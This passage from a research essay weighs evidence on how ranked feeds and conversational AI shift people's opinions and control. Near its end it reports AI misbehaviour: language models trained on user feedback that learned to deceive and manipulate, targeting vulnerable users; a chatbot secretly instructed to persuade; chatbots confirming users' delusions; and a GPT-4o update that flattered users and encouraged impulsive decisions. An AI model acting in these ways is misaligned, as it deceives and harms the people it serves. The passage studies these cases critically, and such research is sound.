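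Australia's planned chronological default would come closer to a national experiment on ranking itself. It would affect creators and politicians as well as readers, so its effect could include much of b. But people could switch the algorithm back on, and Australia has also barred children under 16 from major platforms since December 2025. Because Australia is a single country, researchers would have to compare its trends with those of similar countries, such as New Zealand. The test would be more informative if the government introduced the default state by state, in random order.

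### Older Americans and other countries

In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that polarization rose more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people used the internet and social media much less. This was true of eight measures combined and of all but one of them individually. If feeds were the main cause of polarization, it should have risen fastest among the people who use them most.

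This is strong evidence against a large direct effect, and it agrees with the experiments on Facebook, but it is weaker evidence about b. Older Americans watch a lot of cable news, so if politicians and presenters adopted a style that works on social media, people who had never opened Facebook would still have heard it. Older people might react to it more strongly than the young. Comparing groups within one country cannot exclude this possibility, because every group hears the same politicians.

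Comparing countries partly avoids the problem, since each country has its own politicians and news. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell and colleagues followed 12 rich democracies over about four decades. Polarization rose fastest in the United States. It rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden, where social media are also popular. A Facebook spokeswoman used this kind of comparison to defend the company, telling the Post that polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular if the company were its chief cause.

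These trends make a large positive b in every country unlikely. If feeds had added 0.3 SD over ten years, or 0.03 SD a year, other forces would have had to more than offset that in half of the countries. Much of the American increase also came before ranked feeds existed. But b may differ between countries. A ranking that rewards attacks may have a larger effect in a country with two hostile parties and partisan television than in one where parties must form coalitions. Researchers can't reliably test that explanation against others with only 12 countries that differ in hundreds of ways.

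### What simulations can add

A simulation can run the same society with and without a ranked feed, follow both versions for decades, and show how a result depends on time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The simulated people sometimes took suggestions from a recommendation algorithm and sometimes chose for themselves, and the algorithm retrained on their choices.

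When Barlacchi and colleagues fixed how often simulated shoppers took an algorithm's suggestions, each person's purchases became less varied over time under every algorithm they tried. Yet at the end of the simulation, people who followed the algorithm more often had more varied purchases than those who followed it less. A study that compares heavy and light users at a single moment could therefore make the algorithm look good for variety and miss a decline that affects both groups.

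The decline in variety may come partly from the simulation's assumptions. How often simulated people followed the algorithm mainly affected how varied their choices were at the start, not how that variety changed afterwards. When they chose for themselves, 40% of their options were things they had already bought or played and another 40% were things popular with everyone. This could narrow their choices even if the algorithm had little influence.

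Assumptions matter even more for opinions. Suppose each person's attitude moves by a because of their own feed and by a fraction m of the average change in everyone else's attitude. If everyone gets the feed, the average change is

total effect = a / (1 − m)

| How people respond to one another | m | Total effect if a = 0.03 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Move strongly toward others' opinions | 0.9 | 0.30 SD |
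| Move partly toward them | 0.5 | 0.06 SD |
| Ignore them | 0 | 0.03 SD |
| Move away from them | −0.5 | 0.02 SD |

A small experiment would find 0.03 SD in all four societies, so its result can't show which simulation is right. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review hundreds of such models, including ones where people move toward others' opinions and ones where they move away, and describe connecting the models to real data as an ongoing effort. Until researchers measure m, a simulation's estimate of b mostly reflects the value its designers chose for m.

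The formula narrows the possibilities a little. For a total of 0.33 SD, m would have to be about 0.91, meaning that people take on nine-tenths of any change in the opinions around them. That seems too high for political attitudes. If b is as large as 0.3, the cause is more likely a change in what politicians, creators and news outlets produce than friends copying one another.

Measuring b directly would require changing the feed for whole communities chosen at random, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues also recommend. Suppose towns' average attitudes typically differ by 0.2 SD, and researchers survey enough people in each town to measure its average well. Detecting a total effect of 0.33 SD would take about seven towns with the new feed and seven without it, but detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 700 of each. So a platform could find out with a small experiment whether neighbours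 greatly amplify the effect of a feed. The experiment would still miss any change in national politicians' behaviour, because their posts would reach both groups of towns.

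## Can the power to steer people be measured directly?

An experiment on whole towns would still test only the feeds that researchers or the platform chose to try. A company whose current feed has little effect on anyone's attitudes might be able to change them much more with a different feed. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to measure a platform's capacity to change people, and others how free people are to change course.

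### The largest change a platform could cause

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a population through its choice of algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the set of people who use the service, and |U| is their number. The sum runs over every person u.
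- z(u) is the data describing person u now, such as their weekly hours of political video. The investigator chooses what to include.
- F is the set of algorithms the firm could deploy, and f is one of them.
- z_f(u) is what the same person's data would be if the firm deployed f.
- dist is the distance between the two. For hours of video, it is the difference without its sign.
- E averages over chance, since a person's behaviour varies from day to day.
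- sup, the supremum, is in effect the largest value that any f in F produces.

Suppose three viewers watch 2, 5 and 8 hours of political video a week. Algorithm A would change this to 3, 5 and 8 hours, an average distance of 20 minutes from their current viewing. Algorithm B would change it to 5, 5 and 5 hours, an average distance of 2 hours. If the firm has no other options, P is the larger distance, 2 hours. Yet algorithm B leaves average viewing at 5 hours, so an experiment that compared group averages would find no effect.

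Researchers can't observe the same person under two algorithms at once, so they can usually measure only the difference between averages. That difference is never larger than the average distance, so any measured effect is a lower bound on P. Subject to sampling error, the 0.12 SD shift that Gauthier and colleagues found is therefore a lower bound on X's power over the opinions of people who use its chronological feed. The null results from Facebook don't provide an upper bound, because F includes algorithms that nobody has tested.

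Even the lower bounds may be wrong. The largest of several noisy estimates, such as those for the five redesigned feeds, is likely to be too high. The definition also assumes that the firm deploys f for everyone, so P includes effects that spread from person to person. Experiments on individual users miss these effects.

P can be low either because people are hard to move or because an algorithm has already moved them so firmly that no available algorithm would move them back.

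### Learning and steering

A company's performative power limits how much it can gain by changing people. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, where the company fits a model to people as they are, from steering, where it moves people toward behaviour that suits it better.

Suppose a viewer watches a cooking video on half of all evenings, and the platform wants to predict accurately whether they will watch. It measures error as (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 if not. If the platform predicts 0.9, it also puts the video at the top of the screen, and the viewer watches on 90% of evenings.

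| Prediction | Average error on current behaviour | Average error once the platform acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

A system trained only on past records would choose 0.5, but a company that tried both versions on live users would choose 0.9, because that prediction is self-fulfilling. This is a small example of Russell's argument about predictable users. Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing as one way to optimize for steering.

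They also prove that the gain from steering is at most 4 × L × P, where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. In the example, L is 1 and P is 0.4, since the viewer watches on four more evenings in ten. This gives a limit of 1.6, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The actual gain is 0.16. But if P were 0.01, steering could reduce the error by at most 0.04, and the company would lose little by learning without steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Performative Prediction*, 2023) compare such a company to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

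The result doesn't work in reverse, because a company with a lot of power may choose not to use it. The limit also covers only data that affect the company's objective, so a feed could change users' politics as a side effect even if the company gained nothing from it.

Competition should reduce this power. Hardt and colleagues use a simple model in which people adapt to an algorithm to get a good result from it, as video creators might. In the model, a monopoly has the most power, personalization adds to it, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. Social networks are far from interchangeable, though, as shown by the students who would not leave TikTok unless others did too.

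### What position does to clicks

The first published estimate of performative power was based on an earlier study of search adverts by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Adverts in the top slot get more clicks partly because search engines put better adverts there. Narayanan and Kalyanam therefore compared adverts that only just won the top slot with ones that only just missed it.

Moving an advert from slot 2 to slot 1 added 0.0048 clicks per appearance to a base of 0.0233, a rise of 21%. Over 1,000 appearances, that is about 28 clicks instead of 23. Since the search engine could make this swap on every search, Hardt and colleagues treat 0.0048 as a lower bound on P. They call this a substantial ability to shape which adverts people click on. The gain is substantial for an advertiser, who gets a fifth more visitors, but the swap changes what the searcher does in only about one in 200 searches.

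The effect on ordinary search results is much larger. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured it with a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

| Change on Google | Share of its clicks that the result lost |
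|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| First result moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
| First result moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added | 66% |

The last figure comes from the roughly 3% of clicks where Google would normally have shown a shopping box. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. But Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the alternatives did when they were placed there, so people weren't choosing by position alone.

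The researchers recruited people they knew or contacted personally, so the participants may not represent searchers in general. But the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, which makes the estimate more credible. The Commission had fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their estimates to calculate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and that the site is among the top two results for 70% of those visits. If demotion removes about 53% of the clicks the site gets in those positions, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic.

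### Estimating steerability without an experiment

Outside investigators often can't run experiments on a platform. They could use records of what it recommended and what people watched, but recommendations depend on past viewing. If someone gets many cryptocurrency videos and watches many, either could have caused the other. Comparing people with the same history doesn't help if the algorithm always gives them the same recommendations.

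*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how unexpected events can help solve this problem. It defines steerability as how much a change in the platform's action would change average consumption. In its model, this week's viewing depends on last week's viewing, last week's recommendations and outside shocks. This week's recommendations depend on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations.

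For example, suppose the price of Bitcoin jumps in week 1, and Ana watches many more cryptocurrency videos than Ben. In week 2, other news leads Ben to watch as many as Ana. The platform still recommends more of these videos to Ana, because it partly carries over its recommendations from week 1. If people like Ana then watch more of them than people like Ben in week 3, the recommendations explain the difference.

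Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the general version of this model, an investigator who sees only the latest step needs shocks to viewing in two consecutive periods, and the platform must respond to them. If viewing follows simple linear rules and the investigator has longer records, one shock can be enough.

The comparison between Ana and Ben works only if week 1 affects week 3 solely through what happened in week 2. If Ana's binge gave her a lasting taste that her week 2 viewing didn't reveal, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that taste to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in the data for each week, but such data might miss a slow change in taste.

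The method was tested on American avocado sales, with price standing in for the platform's action, and on artificial data. The avocado test shows the reason for keeping histories short. Adjusting for one past period allowed every necessary comparison, but with nine periods, about half of the histories (73 of 145) had no case with a high price. Neither test involved a recommender system, so the method's accuracy on feeds is unknown.

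### Why clicks move more easily than convictions

Recommender and ranking systems seem to change what people click on and watch more than what they think. Swapping Google's top two results changes clicks on the first by about 0.38 SD within seconds, while seven weeks of X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 SD. This comparison is rough, since the advert effect is only 0.03 SD in the same units because few people click on adverts. But a similar gap appears within single experiments. Kalra's random feed and the slanted recommendations on the imitation of YouTube both changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

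People click on results from a list that the platform has written, often choosing between options that are almost equally good. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that position mattered more for searches with more candidate results, and they suspect this is because those results were closer in relevance. They didn't vary the number of results at random, so this is only a correlation. Still, it makes sense that a little convenience can decide which of two shops a searcher picks for the same kettle, without changing their desire for a kettle.

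A platform that controls the whole list of search results has only a small part in shaping a person's politics, because convictions have many other sources, including family, friends and television. People can also lose friends by changing their convictions, which build up over years, whereas every click is a new decision.

Changes in clicks are also easier to reverse. If Google restores its usual order of results, people will presumably click as before on their next search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume this when they treat searches as independent. A platform's power over clicks can therefore be large but easy to correct, while even a small change in people's convictions could be harder to undo.

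A platform might also change what people do together without changing their convictions. The 2026 paper *Platform-Induced Coordination* describes a theoretical model in which the platform chooses whose posts each user sees, and users follow their own inclinations but also want to act as others do. Showing more posts by keen users raises collective action, and showing more by reluctant users lowers it. These two extremes set the range of outcomes the platform can bring about, so the result is closely related to performative power.

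Someone who would join a protest only if others did might therefore go or stay home depending on their feed. But users in the model don't infer from their feeds how the platform selected the posts. Real users who suspected a slant might discount what they saw, and the model can't show how large the effect would be in practice.

### How hard is it to change course?

Correctability depends on both a platform's performative power, which is what it can do to people, and what people can do in return. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tested whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. The test used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Rakova and Chowdhury had developed for film ratings.

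The measure gives each reader a score for each category in each period. It multiplies each book's rating by how well the book fits the category and adds up the results. The reader's usual range is within two standard deviations of their recent average score. When their score moves from above this range to below it, the barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

Suppose a reader's usual range for thrillers stays at 2 to 10, and her scores are 12, 6, 5, 4 and 1. Her barrier is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. If her scores had been 12, 5 and 1, it would be 5. The lower barrier is meant to reflect that she had to give the system fewer signals before her change of taste showed.

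Rystrøm applied this to Amazon ratings from 1998 to 2018. After adjusting for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and categories, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the whole period. This is one of the few attempts to measure a trend in correctability on a commercial system, but it is weak evidence that the recommender caused the trend:

- Rystrøm had no data on what Amazon recommended, and there was no comparison group without recommendations. Readers' tastes may simply have changed more gradually in later years.
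- Ratings are a poor record of how people use Amazon, which also learns from browsing and purchases. People often rate books to help other customers.
- Few of the observations come from the early years, so those few strongly affect the estimated trend.
- The final sample had only about 51,000 users, from a dataset of some 15 million.

The measure can also only be calculated for people who changed. A reader who wanted to stop getting thrillers but never managed to has no barrier value in the data, although her case is the most worrying. Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" and suggests testing systems with fake profiles, similar to the automated accounts that researchers have used on YouTube.

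### Empowerment in bits

A more general measure comes from information theory. *Empowerment* (2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel between its actions and what it later senses:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what it senses afterwards, and I(A; S) is how many bits you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one that can reliably choose among N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits.

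Suppose a user can ask a feed for more politics or less, and the feed sometimes does the opposite.

| How often the feed does what the user asked | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

At 50%, the setting has no effect. A feed that always did the opposite of what the user asked would give them a full bit again, since they could learn to reverse their requests.

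Empowerment is close to correctability because an effect counts only if the person can perceive it. A fall in empowerment over several years would mean that people's choices made less difference to what happened to them. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A user who thinks a setting works when it does nothing has 1 bit of subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment, and has little reason to look for another remedy. People do sometimes notice a lack of control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration, although the experiments used a simple control task.

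The measure has a serious flaw, which is that it does not capture habit. The maximum covers everything a person could do, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that it is a way to score a situation, not a prediction of behaviour. The regular in the pub can always walk past the gambling machine, so his empowerment falls when debts limit his options but not when the urge to play grows. Empowerment also doesn't account for the value of the options, so a choice among 16 colour schemes scores 4 bits, while a choice between keeping a harmful feed and leaving it scores 1.

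It is also hard to calculate. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers usually approximate it even for artificial agents. To calculate it for a person using a feed, researchers would first have to list the possible actions and outcomes, and the result would depend heavily on that list.

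### What users can do together

Individual empowerment also misses what people can achieve only as a group, such as a campus without TikTok. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about a narrower kind of collective power, in which users coordinate to change what an algorithm learns. Members of a group add a rare signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pair it with the label they want the system to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the population, and the signal otherwise occurs in a share ξ of the data, then

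chance of success ≥ 1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

The group succeeds when the system assigns the label it wanted to an item that carries the signal. If the signal otherwise occurs in one of every 1,000 items, the theorem guarantees that a group of 1% of users will succeed at least 90% of the time. For a group of 0.1% of users, it guarantees almost nothing.

This is encouraging for correctability, because 1% of users is far fewer than it would take to empty a social network. But the theorem assumes the company learns from the data without trying to filter out the signal. Getting a system to promote certain videos also wouldn't reverse changes it had already made to people's tastes.

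### Which parts of the test do these measures cover?

| Measure | Influence | Divergence | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative power | Possible influence, including any not yet used | No | Only indirectly, since better alternatives reduce it |
| Position effects | Yes, on clicks | No | No |
| Steerability | Yes, on consumption | No | No |
| Barrier-to-Exit | No, since it can't isolate the recommender's effect | No | Partly, for people who changed |
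| Empowerment | No | No | Partly, but it misses habit |
| Collective success | No | No | Partly, for groups that coordinate |

None of the measures covers all three parts, and combining them would still leave out divergence. Hardt and colleagues state that power and harm are distinct, and that inferring one from the other takes further argument. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, likewise rates the strength of a system's influence separately from its impact, which can be good or bad.

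Performative power could capture some divergence if investigators chose suitable data. For example, z(u) could be the number of minutes a day that someone spends on an app beyond a limit they set themselves. P would then measure how much the company could change the time people spend beyond their own limits. However, someone who has used the app for ten years may set a different limit than they would have before installing it.

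## Does the evidence on feeds carry over to conversational AI?

A feed can show only what somebody has already posted, which limits its performative power. If nobody has written the post that would change a particular user's mind, no ranking can deliver it. A conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can write that message for the user. It can also answer objections, draw on earlier conversations and carry out tasks, such as drafting a letter or making a plan. By doing a task, it may change what a person does without changing their beliefs.

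However, a chatbot has less control than a feed over the subject, because it mostly responds to questions. Someone who opens a feed for football may be shown posts about an election, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe expects to get one.

Chatbots are also harder to study by turning off a feature. Researchers can turn off a feed's ranking and use the resulting chronological feed as a comparison, but a chatbot has no neutral version. Researchers instead compare two versions of a chatbot, or compare a persuasive conversation with a conversation about something else.

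### How persuasive is one conversation?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written.

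Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring replies to the user did. It made them 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, while giving them information about the user added less than half a point. Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Like a feed, this method ranks candidates by predicted reaction, but the system also writes the candidates. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, but about 30% of the chatbot's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

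Preferences between candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

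Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, including four world champion debaters. The models beat every group, even debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies. The advantage over these debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half. The AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

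*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no evidence that their effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so a survey of attitudes could miss a change in what people do.

Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In the first set of UK experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after slightly more than a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months. By then, the human experts' effect was no longer detectable.

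Most of the effect seems to disappear within weeks, while a small remainder lasts much longer. If the effect had shrunk by the same proportion each month, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, about 83% of it would have remained after the first month, roughly twice what the earlier experiments found. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants. If it is right, the remainder is the part that could build up over many conversations, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

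### What happens when nobody has to talk about politics?

The participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers chose. In the study of candidate preferences, they also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. The results show what a persuasive conversation can do, but not how often people would have one.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared hidden persuasion by a chatbot with open persuasion. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.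 The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support, as if in a referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the text about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
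| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The open conversation had about three times the effect of switching on X's algorithm for seven weeks. The covert effect was close to that of the redesigned feeds, but it was below the study's minimum detectable effect of about 0.05 SD, so the true effect may well be smaller.

Few participants encountered much persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Low exposure only partly explains the weaker effect. After adjusting for exposure, the effect was 0.068 SD, only a fifth of that from the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

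Forced exposure therefore inflates laboratory estimates of political persuasion, perhaps by a factor of ten. That factor comes from one issue and a deliberately restrained instruction, but a company could train a model to persuade or slant its answers across many subjects. Velez and colleagues argue that users would notice a stronger attempt more easily and might leave. Participants did rate the covert version as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also supports this argument. But participants with the covert version trusted the chatbot about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages, so their suspicions had not yet changed their behaviour.

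The effects of tailored persuasion can also cancel out in an average. This chatbot pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other. The researchers could detect the effect because they knew which way the chatbot was pushing each person. Their estimates for the two groups imply that average support changed by only about 0.005 SD, so an outsider who compared average opinion between the two versions would almost certainly have missed the effect.

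### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead them into thinking the forest is scrubland. It could pressure them into putting economic growth above nature, when they would normally put nature first. Or it could draft a public comment for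 them that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so relying on satellite navigation doesn't make a driver disempowered. This definition is close to divergence in the working test, but it also covers false beliefs.

Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential:

| Potential for | Example of a severe case |
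|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the chatbot |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot, in several areas of life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In the typical case of distorted beliefs, the suspicion came from the user, who asked the chatbot to confirm it, got that confirmation and built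 on it.

Sharma and colleagues measure the potential for harm rather than harm itself. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates an opportunity for harm whether or not the doctor abuses it. A transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what they meant. There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a man who is convinced that his neighbours are spying on him would have become just as convinced without a chatbot.

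Some conversations did contain signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot. Some regret probably does go unrecorded for this reason, but the rates could also overstate the harm that Claude caused, since some users would have acted on the same beliefs anyway.

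Small classification errors also matter more when events are rare. Claude's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the headline figure. The differences between subjects are much larger and therefore more reliable.

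The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall.

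Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and also to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Their approval fell below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments. In the studies of feeds, asking people what they wanted was a useful check on what they clicked. Asking is a weaker check here, because someone who has just accepted a false belief will naturally approve of the conversation that supported it.

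### Does heavy use create dependence?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which is long enough to look for some habits forming. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

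In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers did not randomize how long people used it, and an unhappy month may lead someone to talk to a chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for what happened during the month. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, for example, both their loneliness and their use may rise.

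The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbot use changed people on average. It did randomize people to voice or text, and voice users were slightly less dependent than text users who spent the same time on ChatGPT. But voice also led people to use ChatGPT longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Six minutes is ordinary for a voice user, so a text user who reaches it is keener than the typical person in either group. Comparing people with equal use could therefore make voice look protective even if it has no effect on dependence.

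The experiment that paid Americans to use their apps less was better designed for this question because it assigned the payments at random. The same method would work for chatbots, but it would need heavier users than those in the chatbot study. The average participant in that study talked for only about five minutes a day, and dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

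### Training a chatbot on approval

Training a chatbot to earn users' approval gives it an incentive to change or deceive them, much as training a feed for long-run clicks does. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this by using reinforcement learning to reward language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally.

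This kind of targeting is hard to detect from an average across users. Suppose manipulation makes a vulnerable 2% of users one standard deviation (SD) worse off and affects nobody else. Users are then 0.02 SD worse off on average, and an experiment would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the change. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance, 16 per group would be enough.

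Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and later evidence on commercial training is less dramatic. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which scores possible replies and serves as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how often the selected replies were disempowering. At least on these prompts, the reward would neither have taught Claude to disempower people nor stopped it from doing so.

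### How OpenAI missed a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, using a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new reward, combined with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

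The company had several chances to notice before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Specific test for flattery | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because it trusted users' reactions more than testers' impressions. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly raise flattery, but *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that people given the update in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily, so the flattery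 counted as an improvement.

Ordinary users exposed the problem soon after the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, sharing examples such as ChatGPT saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Outsiders could expect to take much longer than this to detect a harmful change to a feed. Anyone can copy a chatbot's flattery from the screen, whereas a feed's users can't see the posts that the ranking left out. The change to the chatbot was also sudden, so people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before.

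Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the late-March version of ChatGPT that the company restored was also too flattering. He had been receiving emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. An A/B test that measures average satisfaction would be unlikely to reveal such cases, though they don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises.

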